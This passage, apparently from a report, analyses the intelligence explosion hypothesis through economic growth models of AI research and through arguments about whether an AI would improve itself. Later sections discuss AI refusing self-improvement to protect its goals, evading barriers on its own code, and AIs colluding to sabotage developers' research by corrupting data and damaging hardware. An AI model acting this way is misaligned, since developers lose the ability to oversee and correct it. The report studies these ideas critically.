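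This is good evidence against inferring an intelligence explosion from the growth of hardware. It is weaker evidence about intelligence itself, because the result depends on the scale. Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength in chess, are logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds. Chalmers conceded in 2010 that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails, and Thorstad's objection has the same problem. Self-improvement depends on how much better a system becomes at designing AI, and chess strength is a poor guide to that on either scale.

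### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis was a comparison between Alan Turing and an average human. He suggested that the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, but that Turing's work led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the start of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that the thesis holds over a long series of improvements. Chalmers also treats design ability as if it were intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have done what he did. It is also not obvious that his advantage in design ability was small. These replies are convincing and leave the proportionality thesis with almost no direct support, though they do not show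 that it is false.

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* has a different form:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed to add a further unit of intelligence. If optimisation power is high while recalcitrance stays low for long enough, an intelligence explosion results.

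Thorstad finds three kinds of support for this in Bostrom's book. The first is a set of plausible ways to improve an AI, such as simplifying an emulated brain, training a system on the whole Library of Congress, or adding hardware. Thorstad accepts these but sees no reason to think they would produce superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might be enough, or that machines might pass a point at which general reasoning takes over. Thorstad thinks these suggestions restate the hope without giving evidence for it.

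The third sort is historical. Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, a rate he describes as roughly in line with Moore's law combined with advances in software. This would mean recalcitrance falls as capacity rises. In his model, once the system does its own design work, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. But effort was not constant. The semiconductor industry needed about eighteen times as much research to keep Moore's law going, which suggests that recalcitrance in hardware has been rising. This is the most damaging of Thorstad's replies because it relies on evidence that Bostrom himself cites.

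### Answers to Thorstad

Progress can accelerate even while research productivity falls. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that standard economic models with strongly diminishing returns to innovation still predict accelerating growth, if AI can replace human workers at most tasks and if money can buy more AI workers. The amount of research can then grow faster than the difficulty of the problems. Suppose that each doubling of AI ability also doubles the research done per month, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, progress speeds up, and the next two doublings take 9 months and then less than 7. If every doubling takes three times as much work, progress slows down, and they take 18 months and then 27.

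Thorstad knows this, and he notes that many arguments for the hypothesis include diminishing returns in their models. He also says that his reasons do not show that an explosion is physically impossible, only that its defenders need strong arguments. Erdil and Besiroglu's result concerns economic output, and a huge number of machines at about human level could make an economy grow very fast without any of them being superintelligent.

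The assumption about buying more AI workers is also open to dispute. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author, answers Thorstad and other critics. A reader objected that two copies of one AI are not like two researchers with different training and ideas. The co-author replied with an imagined researcher, the talented Ava, whose copies could retrain and develop ideas of their own, whereas a company that hires ever more human engineers has to settle for less able ones. The reader granted that a few Avas might raise output roughly in proportion, but thought that a large company made up entirely of Avas would share all her blind spots. They therefore disagreed mainly about large numbers of copies, which an explosion would probably need.

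Another answer is that Thorstad may be conflating a sudden explosion with one that merely accelerates. He argues that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, since intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. But Chalmers allows decades for each step, so a thousandfold rise in twenty years would easily meet his timetable. The plain-language version of Thorstad's paper differs even more from Chalmers's timetable. Harris, in *Summary*, describes the hypothesis as one on which AI takes "years or months at the most" to become many times more intelligent than any human. Thorstad's objections are strongest against Bostrom, who thought it highly likely that the rise would take years at most, and perhaps only minutes. They still have some force against a rise over decades, but that would leave more time to build factories, find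 new methods and work around bottlenecks.

Some later defenders have retreated to the slower version. Davidson and his co-author distinguish a weak from a strong form of the hypothesis, and argue that the weak form is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but defends the more moderate view that recursive self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. This position is reasonable but far weaker than Good's "unquestionably", and a change can matter for safety without bringing machines anywhere near transhuman level.

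### Certainty, high probability or any real chance

The objections are enough to make the conclusion uncertain. Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis to hold over perhaps a hundred steps. If it had a 99% chance of holding at each step, and the steps were independent, the chance of it holding at all of them would be about 37%. These figures are only illustrative, and the steps are surely not independent, since a method that has worked fifty times will probably work again. But nobody has evidence to justify near-certainty about the whole series, and defeaters would lower the chance further.

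The objections do less to undermine the claim that an intelligence explosion is highly probable. Thorstad shows that Chalmers's Turing example and Bostrom's reading of Moore's law do not support this claim, so anyone who still holds it needs other grounds. But weaknesses in these arguments do not show that an explosion is improbable. Thorstad sometimes goes further than his evidence. He writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", whereas his argument supports only the conclusion that nobody should place substantial confidence in it. Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of the working paper, but in the published abstract he calls them "undersupported", which fits his argument better.

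The objections still leave some real chance. Chalmers and Thorstad are closer on this point than *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) suggests when it presents them as opposing sides. Chalmers claims that the case is good enough to take seriously, and Thorstad calls for low confidence, so both could accept a probability of a few per cent. In 2012 Chalmers wrote that even a 1% chance of an explosion within a century would clearly justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

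Another route does not depend on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers asks what would happen if machines could become only slightly more intelligent than humans but could run very fast and in large numbers. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and he thinks it would be close to AI++ even if nobody ever found a much better design for a mind. Thorstad's points about chips, energy and factories apply here too, so this route is no more certain than the other. But even if the design of intelligence were proven to have diminishing returns, there would still be some chance of reaching something close to transhuman level.

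## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it stall?

Chalmers and Thorstad disagree mainly about whether better machines would find further improvements fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems. Economists have a standard equation for this kind of research, and since 2024 several have applied it to AI. The equation gives the conditions for progress to accelerate, and researchers now have rough estimates of the quantities in it.

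### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how research raises the level of technology. Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, so dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) measures how productive each of them is. λ (lambda) is at most 1 and measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers repeat one another's work or spend time coordinating. β (beta) is greater than zero and measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances.

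Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as technology improves. If β is 0.5, for example, the growth rate halves every time A quadruples. Technology still improves every year, but by a smaller and smaller percentage. Jones attributed the steady growth of the past to a rising population, which supplied more researchers.

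AI could take over the role that population played. Suppose that an AI can do research as well as a human, and let A stand for its efficiency, meaning the amount of work it does with a given amount of computing power. If C is the computing power available for research, the AI workforce is L = C × A. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Putting this into the equation gives

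dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). If nobody adds any computing power, the growth rate now rises with A as long as λ is larger than β. Progress accelerates because the extra researchers speed up discovery by more than the harder problems slow it down. If β is larger than λ, progress slows down even though AI does all of the research.

The literature reports this threshold in two ways that are easy to confuse. Ord uses the exponent 1 + λ − β and calls it r. Others use the ratio λ/β, and some of them also call it r. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ otherwise. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, Ord's r is 1.3 and the ratio is 2. Anyone who put that ratio into Ord's equation would predict much more explosive growth than those values support.

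The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. It is about 1.7 if each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, and about 0.6 if each takes three times as much.

Ord points out that this is a model of a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, since A measures how efficiently the AI works, not how clever it is. He treats the model as something like a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. That seems right, but the equation provides no evidence that they would succeed. It describes the route to transhuman level through speed and numbers, which Chalmers thought might be enough without a better design for a mind.

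### Three growth paths

The exponent has a large effect on how fast ability grows. Suppose ability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to ability raised to the power 0.5, 1 or 1.5. The time to reach a given level is the sum of all the small gains along the way, each divided by the growth rate at that point. For the power 0.5, the time from 1 to 100 is 2 × (√100 − √1), or 18 years.

| Yearly growth | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 100 | Years to reach 10,000 |
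|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to the power 0.5 | 4.3 | 18 | 198 |
| Ability to the power 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Ability to the power 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.98 |

With a power of 0.5, growth slows from 100% a year at the start to 10% a year when ability reaches 100. With a power of 1, growth is exponential. With a power of 1.5, growth speeds up so much that ability becomes infinite after two years.

All three paths reach 100. If that were transhuman level, even a system whose progress kept slowing down would get there in 18 years. Reaching transhuman level therefore requires enough time and growth that doesn't level off too early, but not acceleration. If all three paths started at a tenth of the speed, they would take 180, 46 and 18 years. 180 years is much too long for the careful version of the inevitability claim, which allows only decades.

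A system whose improvement accelerates may still never reach transhuman level. It could speed up from 1 to 3 and then stop for good at 5. The Jones equation cannot represent such a stop because A keeps growing forever, if very slowly, however large β is. Ord notes that this comes from the equation's simple form and that slightly more flexible equations easily produce a ceiling. He lists several possible limits. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. The available training data may lack much of what a system needs to know in some fields. The first AI in the series may also have limitations that none of its successors overcome.

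A sceptic who denies that general AI would ever reach transhuman level therefore needs evidence of a low ceiling, like the one that stops the series of halving gains at 120, and not only evidence that β is larger than λ. It is easier to argue only that general AI would not reach that level quickly.

### How long each round takes

In the equation, ability becomes infinite at year 2 partly because improvement is continuous, so each gain immediately speeds up the next. In reality, people or machines have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build another. Ord examined how this generation time affects growth.

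He proved that singular growth, in which ability goes to infinity at a finite date, requires generation times that shrink fast enough to add up to a finite period, and gains that add up without bound. The proof has three cases. If only finitely many rounds fit in before some date, and each adds a finite amount, ability is finite on that date. If infinitely many rounds fit in but the gains have a finite total, ability never passes a fixed limit. If infinitely many rounds fit in and the gains have no bound, ability passes every level before the date arrives.

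Very large gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Suppose successive generations take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The total time is infinite, so growth is never singular, even if each generation multiplies ability by 2 raised to the power of the current ability. If generation n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the times shrink only very slightly faster, but their total is finite, and growth is singular even if the gains are only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

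Ord illustrates the point with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computing speed doubles every two years, and then AI researchers who run on those computers take over the work. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point computing speed is infinite.

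If each round has a minimum length, computer speed no longer becomes infinite. Suppose no round can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make a new chip. The first four rounds then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and every later round takes 3 months. At the end of year 4, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. After that, their speed grows sixteenfold every year.

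Even at that rate, computing speed reaches about a thousand times its starting level in five and a quarter years, compared with just under four in Solomonoff's version. If each round took at least a year, it would take 11 years. Ord's theorem is therefore a strong objection to models that predict infinite ability, but a weak one to the claim that AI would rise very quickly to a high, finite level. Ord himself says that a steady tenfold speed-up of AI research might be dangerously fast.

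Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times, meaning the time each round of improvement takes, can come arbitrarily close to zero. A round that requires replacing today's most advanced chip-printing machines may take decades, while one that improves the main phase of a model's training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software that connects it to its tools in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so the gains would probably soon run out. Ord suggests that progress would first speed up as machines take over the work and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, progress would settle into a fast exponential if each round multiplies ability by the same factor. Finally, it would level off at some ceiling.

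Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit with a different model. He compares how strongly an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. If the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, but by no more than that ratio each cycle. With a ratio of 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement at most doubles every six months, no matter how many researchers and chips a company adds.

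In Burtsev's basic model, extra researchers and chips speed up progress without changing the ratio. AI could therefore improve very quickly without amplifying itself, or begin to amplify itself before anyone noticed a change in pace. The ratio also doesn't have to stay above 1. If a given approach to AI has a limit, research gets harder as systems near it, and the self-amplifying phase ends. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start another such phase.

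### The elasticity condition

The threshold of λ against β assumes that AI supplies all of the labour and that efficiency is all that matters. Cunningham and colleagues derived a more general condition in September 2026, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. Their basic model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms affect how easily researchers find further ones, and better algorithms also make AI more capable, which helps with the research. Progress in algorithms accelerates with no growth in outside inputs if

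(algorithms → discovery) + (algorithms → capability) × (capability → discovery) > 1

where each arrow stands for an elasticity. As an illustration, suppose that algorithms that are 1% better raise the rate of discovery directly by 0.4%. They also raise AI capability by 1%, and each 1% of capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%. The sum is 0.4 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the growth rate falls as algorithms improve. If AI became more useful for research and the last figure rose to 0.7, the sum would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. The Jones equation with AI researchers is a special case. The direct effect is 1 − β and the loop through AI contributes λ, so the sum passes 1 when λ is larger than β.

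The strength of the loop through AI is the product of its links, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. Even an AI that was brilliant at finding algorithms would add little if better algorithms had stopped making AI more capable. The condition also doesn't include the share of research that AI does, so the sum can be below 1 with full automation or above 1 with only partial automation. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the sum below 1 for now but rising.

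The elasticities can also change as AI improves. If they fall, the most likely reason is a bottleneck. If AI can write code but cannot judge which ideas are worth trying, human judgement will limit research however much code the AI writes. Computing power could also be a bottleneck, because both the experiments and the AIs doing the research need it. High-quality data may run short too, although Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers on both sides of that question.

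The size of training runs may be another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that improved algorithms have mostly helped in very large training runs. If that remains true, better algorithms would eventually stop helping a lab with a fixed amount of computing power. But labs may have found algorithms of this kind because their computing power was growing so fast. A lab whose supply of chips stopped growing would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, and an AI could look for them too.

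AI will probably be much better at some parts of the research than at others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause temporary "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process a hundred times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. Progress would look very fast for a while, but even if the process became free, training would still cost $50 million, half the original amount. A spurt can also end because there is little left to gain. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. A few years of acceleration would therefore be weak evidence that AI was on its way to transhuman levels.

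AI may also get better at AI research without getting better at most other things. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help to improve algorithms narrow capabilities, and those that matter for the wider economy broad capabilities. Only narrow capabilities appear in the condition. They think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, because a computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, while it is harder to check whether a business strategy or legal argument is good. The resulting system could be far better than humans at optimising code and solving mathematical problems but unremarkable at other tasks.

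A system that improved itself only at narrow tasks would not count as transhuman. A general AI would start out with broad abilities, but these could improve much more slowly than its narrow ones. Ord similarly writes that, even with unlimited computing power, it isn't clear that current training methods would succeed in fields with no clean way to score an answer. But a narrow system might discover something widely useful, such as an algorithm that lets AI learn from very few examples, and its progress would then spread to other areas.

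Most of these models keep computing power fixed to isolate the effect of software. Outside the models, more capable AI earns money that its owners can spend on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this spending adds further feedback loops, which are slower but can push the total over the threshold when software alone falls short. A shortage of chips might therefore interrupt an acceleration for several years without ending it.

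### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers cannot measure λ and β separately very well, but they can estimate their ratio. If progress has been roughly steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1. They also list other estimates of algorithmic progress, from about 2.5-fold a year for the main phase of training in the largest models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in research effort, those estimates would give ratios of about 0.8 and 2.1.

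*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate and also changes the model. Tadepalli objects that the Jones equation treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This is close to the objection that a company staffed by copies of one talented researcher would share all her blind spots.

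Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, how much of that work it can do with a given amount of computing power. In his model, progress accelerates only if both rise fast enough. If only efficiency rises, AI finishes its own tasks very quickly, but research is still held up by the tasks that humans must do. The AI workforce doesn't grow if only capability rises, because the same computing power is spread over more tasks.

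He estimates returns of 3.45 on capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 on efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), and each has to be above 1. The efficiency figure is based on efficiency rising about 2.5 times a year while the staff of AI labs grows about 2.4 times a year, so a small error in either rate would be enough to put it below 1.

When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible range of each input, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and the data come from the past. His finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws is more robust. How fast efficiency improves accounted for more of the uncertainty than all his other inputs combined. Progress never accelerated when this speed was in its lowest fifth, but accelerated in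 85% of the draws when it was in its highest fifth.

He compares his efficiency figure with earlier estimates of the returns to software research. One range comes from *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), which argues that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
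| Efficiency of AI on fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Several kinds of software (Eth and Davidson) | none given | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the one for language models has a range that stays clearly above 1. All of the estimates come from a period when humans did nearly all of the research, but the models assume that adding AI researchers would have the same effect as adding human ones. AI copies might duplicate one another's work more than humans do, which would lower λ, or they might share results so quickly that they duplicate less.

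### Would computing power run short?

Even a ratio well above 1 would not produce acceleration if the extra researchers had no computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli says his model leaves out this limit, since it counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers.

Training a new AI system from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often takes expensive experiments. Eth and Davidson consider both obstacles and conclude that workarounds are possible. One workaround, which Ord discusses, is for each system to speed up the training of the next. Ord notes that they don't suggest this could go on indefinitely, and he expects training time to stop falling at some limit.

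Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. It is above 1 if a lab can make up for scarce computing power with more or better thinking, for example by choosing its experiments more carefully, and below 1 if the lab needs both.

In their model, if this number is above 1, the old threshold applies and progress accelerates when λ is larger than β. If it is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by the weight of labour in research, so with a weight of one half, a λ of 0.6 would count as 0.3. If it is below 1, computing power limits how much research any number of AI workers can do, and progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find that last condition fairly implausible, because human researchers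 alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

To estimate the number, they looked at how four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing power became cheaper relative to staff. They got two very different answers:

- When they counted raw computing power, the estimate was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace it.
- When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

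The answers differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, but the largest models grew so quickly that a single experiment at the frontier became more expensive. The dispute therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, cheap computing power lets them run many useful experiments. If new ideas can only be proven at full size, better AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips. AI could change the answer by becoming much better than humans at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, a possibility that the second estimate leaves out.

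Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and had to piece together many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year went into final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but both results could be wrong if it changed a lot.

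The more optimistic result is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. When Whitfill and Wu used only the years from 2020, the estimate fell to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When they calculated the price of computing power in another way, it fell to 0.89. They describe these results as similar to the main ones, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold in their own model. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

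Even if the pessimistic answer is right, AI would keep progressing, but the pace of research would depend on the supply of computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues report has been growing about 3.3-fold a year worldwide. AI could still reach transhuman level at that pace if the supply kept growing for long enough and nothing else capped its abilities below that level.

### Why generality does not settle the question

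A general AI can do AI research by definition, so it can supply the labour in the Jones equation. But the definition doesn't determine how much its copies would duplicate one another's work, how quickly ideas would get harder to find, how far thinking can replace experiments, or how long it takes to train a successor. People have to measure these. If λ were 0.6, the same general AI would make progress speed up if β were 0.4, but progress would slow down if β were 0.8.

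Better measurements would help only up to a point. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, no measurement over a limited period can prove whether growth will become singular. The models are also extremely sensitive near the threshold, where most current estimates lie. An efficiency return of 0.99 eventually leads to a slowdown and one of 1.07 can lead to an explosion, but Tadepalli says the difference between those two numbers isn't meaningful with the present data.

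## Would an AI improve itself, and would people let it?

In the growth models, AI systems do whatever research their computing power allows. But a general AI might decline to do this research, or people might stop it from doing so. Chalmers listed both possibilities among his defeaters.

### Why an AI might try to improve itself

The standard argument that an AI would improve itself comes from *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007). He claimed that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted", and that self-improvement is one of them.

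Omohundro presented the paper at a conference in March 2008. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. His running example is a chess-playing robot. Most of the robot's actions affect a single game, but a better algorithm improves every future game. The robot therefore has a strong reason to look for better algorithms, and so does a system with almost any other goal.

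A bad change would last just as long. If it subtly altered the robot's goals, the new robot might spend its whole future on something the old one did not value. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely and make their goals explicit before changing anything. He also expected them to protect those goals from later changes, except in a few odd cases.

He thought it hopeless to try to keep these systems from improving themselves. If designers denied a system access to its own code, it would look for a way around the barrier. If they gave it a revulsion against changing itself, it might build a second system to make the changes. He called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and noted that human self-improvement was already an $8 billion industry. But trying to improve doesn't guarantee large gains, since few of that industry's customers can have ended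 up far above human level.

The argument that a general AI would improve itself depends on several assumptions. The system must have a goal that lasts long enough for an upgrade to help, since an AI whose task ends in an hour gains nothing from an improvement that takes a day. It must also foresee the effects of changing itself, and the benefit must outweigh the effort and risk. A general AI need not have a lasting goal. It could do excellent research when asked and have no goal of its own between tasks.

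Omohundro supported his picture of a goal-directed AI with a theorem from economics, which says that an agent can be exploited if its choices don't maximise expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. A self-improving AI, he argued, would remove such faults before anyone could exploit them. But the theorem only requires preferences to be consistent, and a system could consistently prefer that nobody build an improved version of it. Building a second system to make the improvements would go against that preference too. So Omohundro showed that many goals give an AI a reason to improve itself, but other reasons may outweigh it.

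### Why an AI might refuse

An AI's drive to improve itself can conflict with its drive to protect its goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that for most AIs the second drive should outweigh the first, because an improved AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that superhuman AI threatens humans. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" metaphorically, to mean only that a capable goal-directed system would act as if it had these states.

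Salib borrows three premises from the usual case for AI risk:

- A system of any level of ability can have any goal.
- Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown.
- It is hard to make a system's goals match those of its maker, which is the problem of alignment.

None of these premises depends on the maker being human. Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more capable AI to collect steel. The steel collector then starts to take apart its maker's hardware. Giving the new AI the same goal may not help, because if each AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the first has created a stronger competitor.

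Salib argues that training an AI and its successor on the same objective might not give them the same goals, because an AI may not care about the objective it was trained on. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting every key, although half were now useless. It had learned a goal that coincided with the intended one during training. Similarly, an AI trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal, while a successor trained on the same objective might find that casting works better and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips but would be a failure by the first AI's standards. The first AI could not simply copy its real goals into the successor, because they are spread across billions of parameters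 that nobody yet knows how to read.

Whether an AI acts on this threat depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and aligning an improved version. Salib considers all six orders. If alignment comes before recognition, the AI improves itself as far as it can without pausing. If self-improvement comes first and recognition second, it starts improving itself, then stops once it recognises the risk. If recognition comes first, it waits until it can both improve itself and align the result.

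He thinks AIs will probably recognize the risk from AI first, become able to improve AI next, and solve alignment last. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, only a small number can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He argues that if alignment were easier than improving AI, humans would soon solve it, since they can already improve AI. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human level, "at least if the AIs have any say".

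### How long would a refusal last?

An AI can recognise a risk without acting on it. Salib reports that GPT-4 could readily explain the danger, including the danger that one AI poses to another. Yet AI systems already write code for their successors when people ask them to. Salib could answer that these systems do not yet pursue goals of their own strongly enough to refuse, but his prediction would then cover only AIs that put such goals ahead of their developers' instructions. In a footnote, he excludes tool-like systems that people use to improve AI, which he considers a serious danger but not self-improvement in his sense. They count under this report's broader definition of recursive self-improvement.

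Even an AI that put its own goals first could make some improvements fairly safely. For example, running the same trained network on faster chips would change nothing in the network. Salib accepts that this is relatively low-risk, but replies that the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. It might not need a factory, though, because its developers are already buying it more chips. Salib also argues that a mind running at enormous speed would face such different circumstances that its priorities might shift. That may be true of a millionfold speed-up, but a twofold one seems unlikely to have this effect.

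Copying raises the problem of competition again. If an AI's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, each copy is a rival. Salib thinks goals of this kind are likely, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. Large groups can also behave in ways that no member intended, as companies and governments do. An AI could reduce these risks by making few copies and deleting each one when its task is done. More speed and more copies also drive growth in Ord's "labour explosion", so the safer improvements could take an AI some way towards transhuman levels. But many efficiency gains come from new algorithms that require training a new system, which would bring back the alignment problem.

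An AI might also accept the risk. Suppose it expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it stays as it is, 100 if it builds a successor that shares its goal, and none if it builds one that doesn't. If it maximises expected achievement, as Omohundro assumed, it should build the successor whenever the chance of a shared goal is above 10%. If it expects its developers to replace it soon, it may achieve only 1 unit by waiting, which lowers the threshold to 1%. Salib himself notes that developers are likely to stop running obsolete models. The AI would therefore refuse only if it thought that alignment was very unlikely to work, or that failure would be much worse than achieving nothing.

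The AI could also stop refusing to improve itself because it has solved alignment on its own. Salib allows for this, but hopes that humans would have a fair chance of solving it first, since both sides would start with roughly equal ability. However, thousands of copies of the AI working day and night might have an advantage over human researchers. The inevitability claim allows decades for self-improvement, so a pause of a few years would hardly affect it. If the AI did find a solution, its successors would share its goals, whatever those were, which could be bad for people.

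The most serious problem with the predicted plateau is that developers can build successors even if the AI doesn't want them to. They could retrain a system that refused to help, use a more willing one, or do the work themselves. Salib concedes that humans would probably keep making more capable AIs, but suggests that the first few AIs able to improve themselves might work together to prevent this. They might show one another their code to prove their intentions, then corrupt researchers' data, add bugs and damage hardware. This scenario offers little reassurance, because AIs that secretly sabotaged their developers' research would already be out of human control.

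### One system or many

Salib's argument, if it works, makes it unlikely that any particular AI would improve itself. It does far less to show that none would. In the 2010 debate over the Singularity Institute's claims, one commenter guessed that 75% of general AIs would modify themselves, because nobody had forbidden them to. He thought that 95% of those would begin by making a backup, and that about half the methods of comparing the new version with the backup would keep the improvements and throw out the bad changes. Multiplying these figures gives

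0.75 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.36

which he gave as 35%. He then added that people would keep making general AIs until they got one that improved itself.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the odds for each. If each of ten independent attempts has a 35% chance of success, the chance that all fail is 0.65^10, or about 1.3%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%. Another participant thought that people would build more than 99% of human-level AIs in ways that made significant self-improvement unlikely. If the chance per system were 1%, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% with ten independent attempts and about 63% with a hundred.

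As in the earlier example of fifty general AIs, it is generous to assume that each system's chance of success is independent of the others'. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some obstacle stops every system, such as a shortage of computing power or a reason to refuse that occurs to all of them. If there is no such obstacle, suppose each system has a 70% chance of succeeding. Each system then has a 35% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds never rises above 50%, however many people build.

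| Attempts | Independent, 35% each | 50% chance that one obstacle stops all | One obstacle decides every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% | 35% |

The commenter's percentages were guesses, and the other figures here are only illustrations. He was estimating the chance that a system would succeed in improving itself at all, so even the 99% is not the probability of reaching transhuman level. A system that made itself 5% better and then ran out of ideas would count as a success.

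### Would people stop it?

The commenter's last remark, that people would keep building, is a prediction about human choices, and events in 2026 give some evidence about it.

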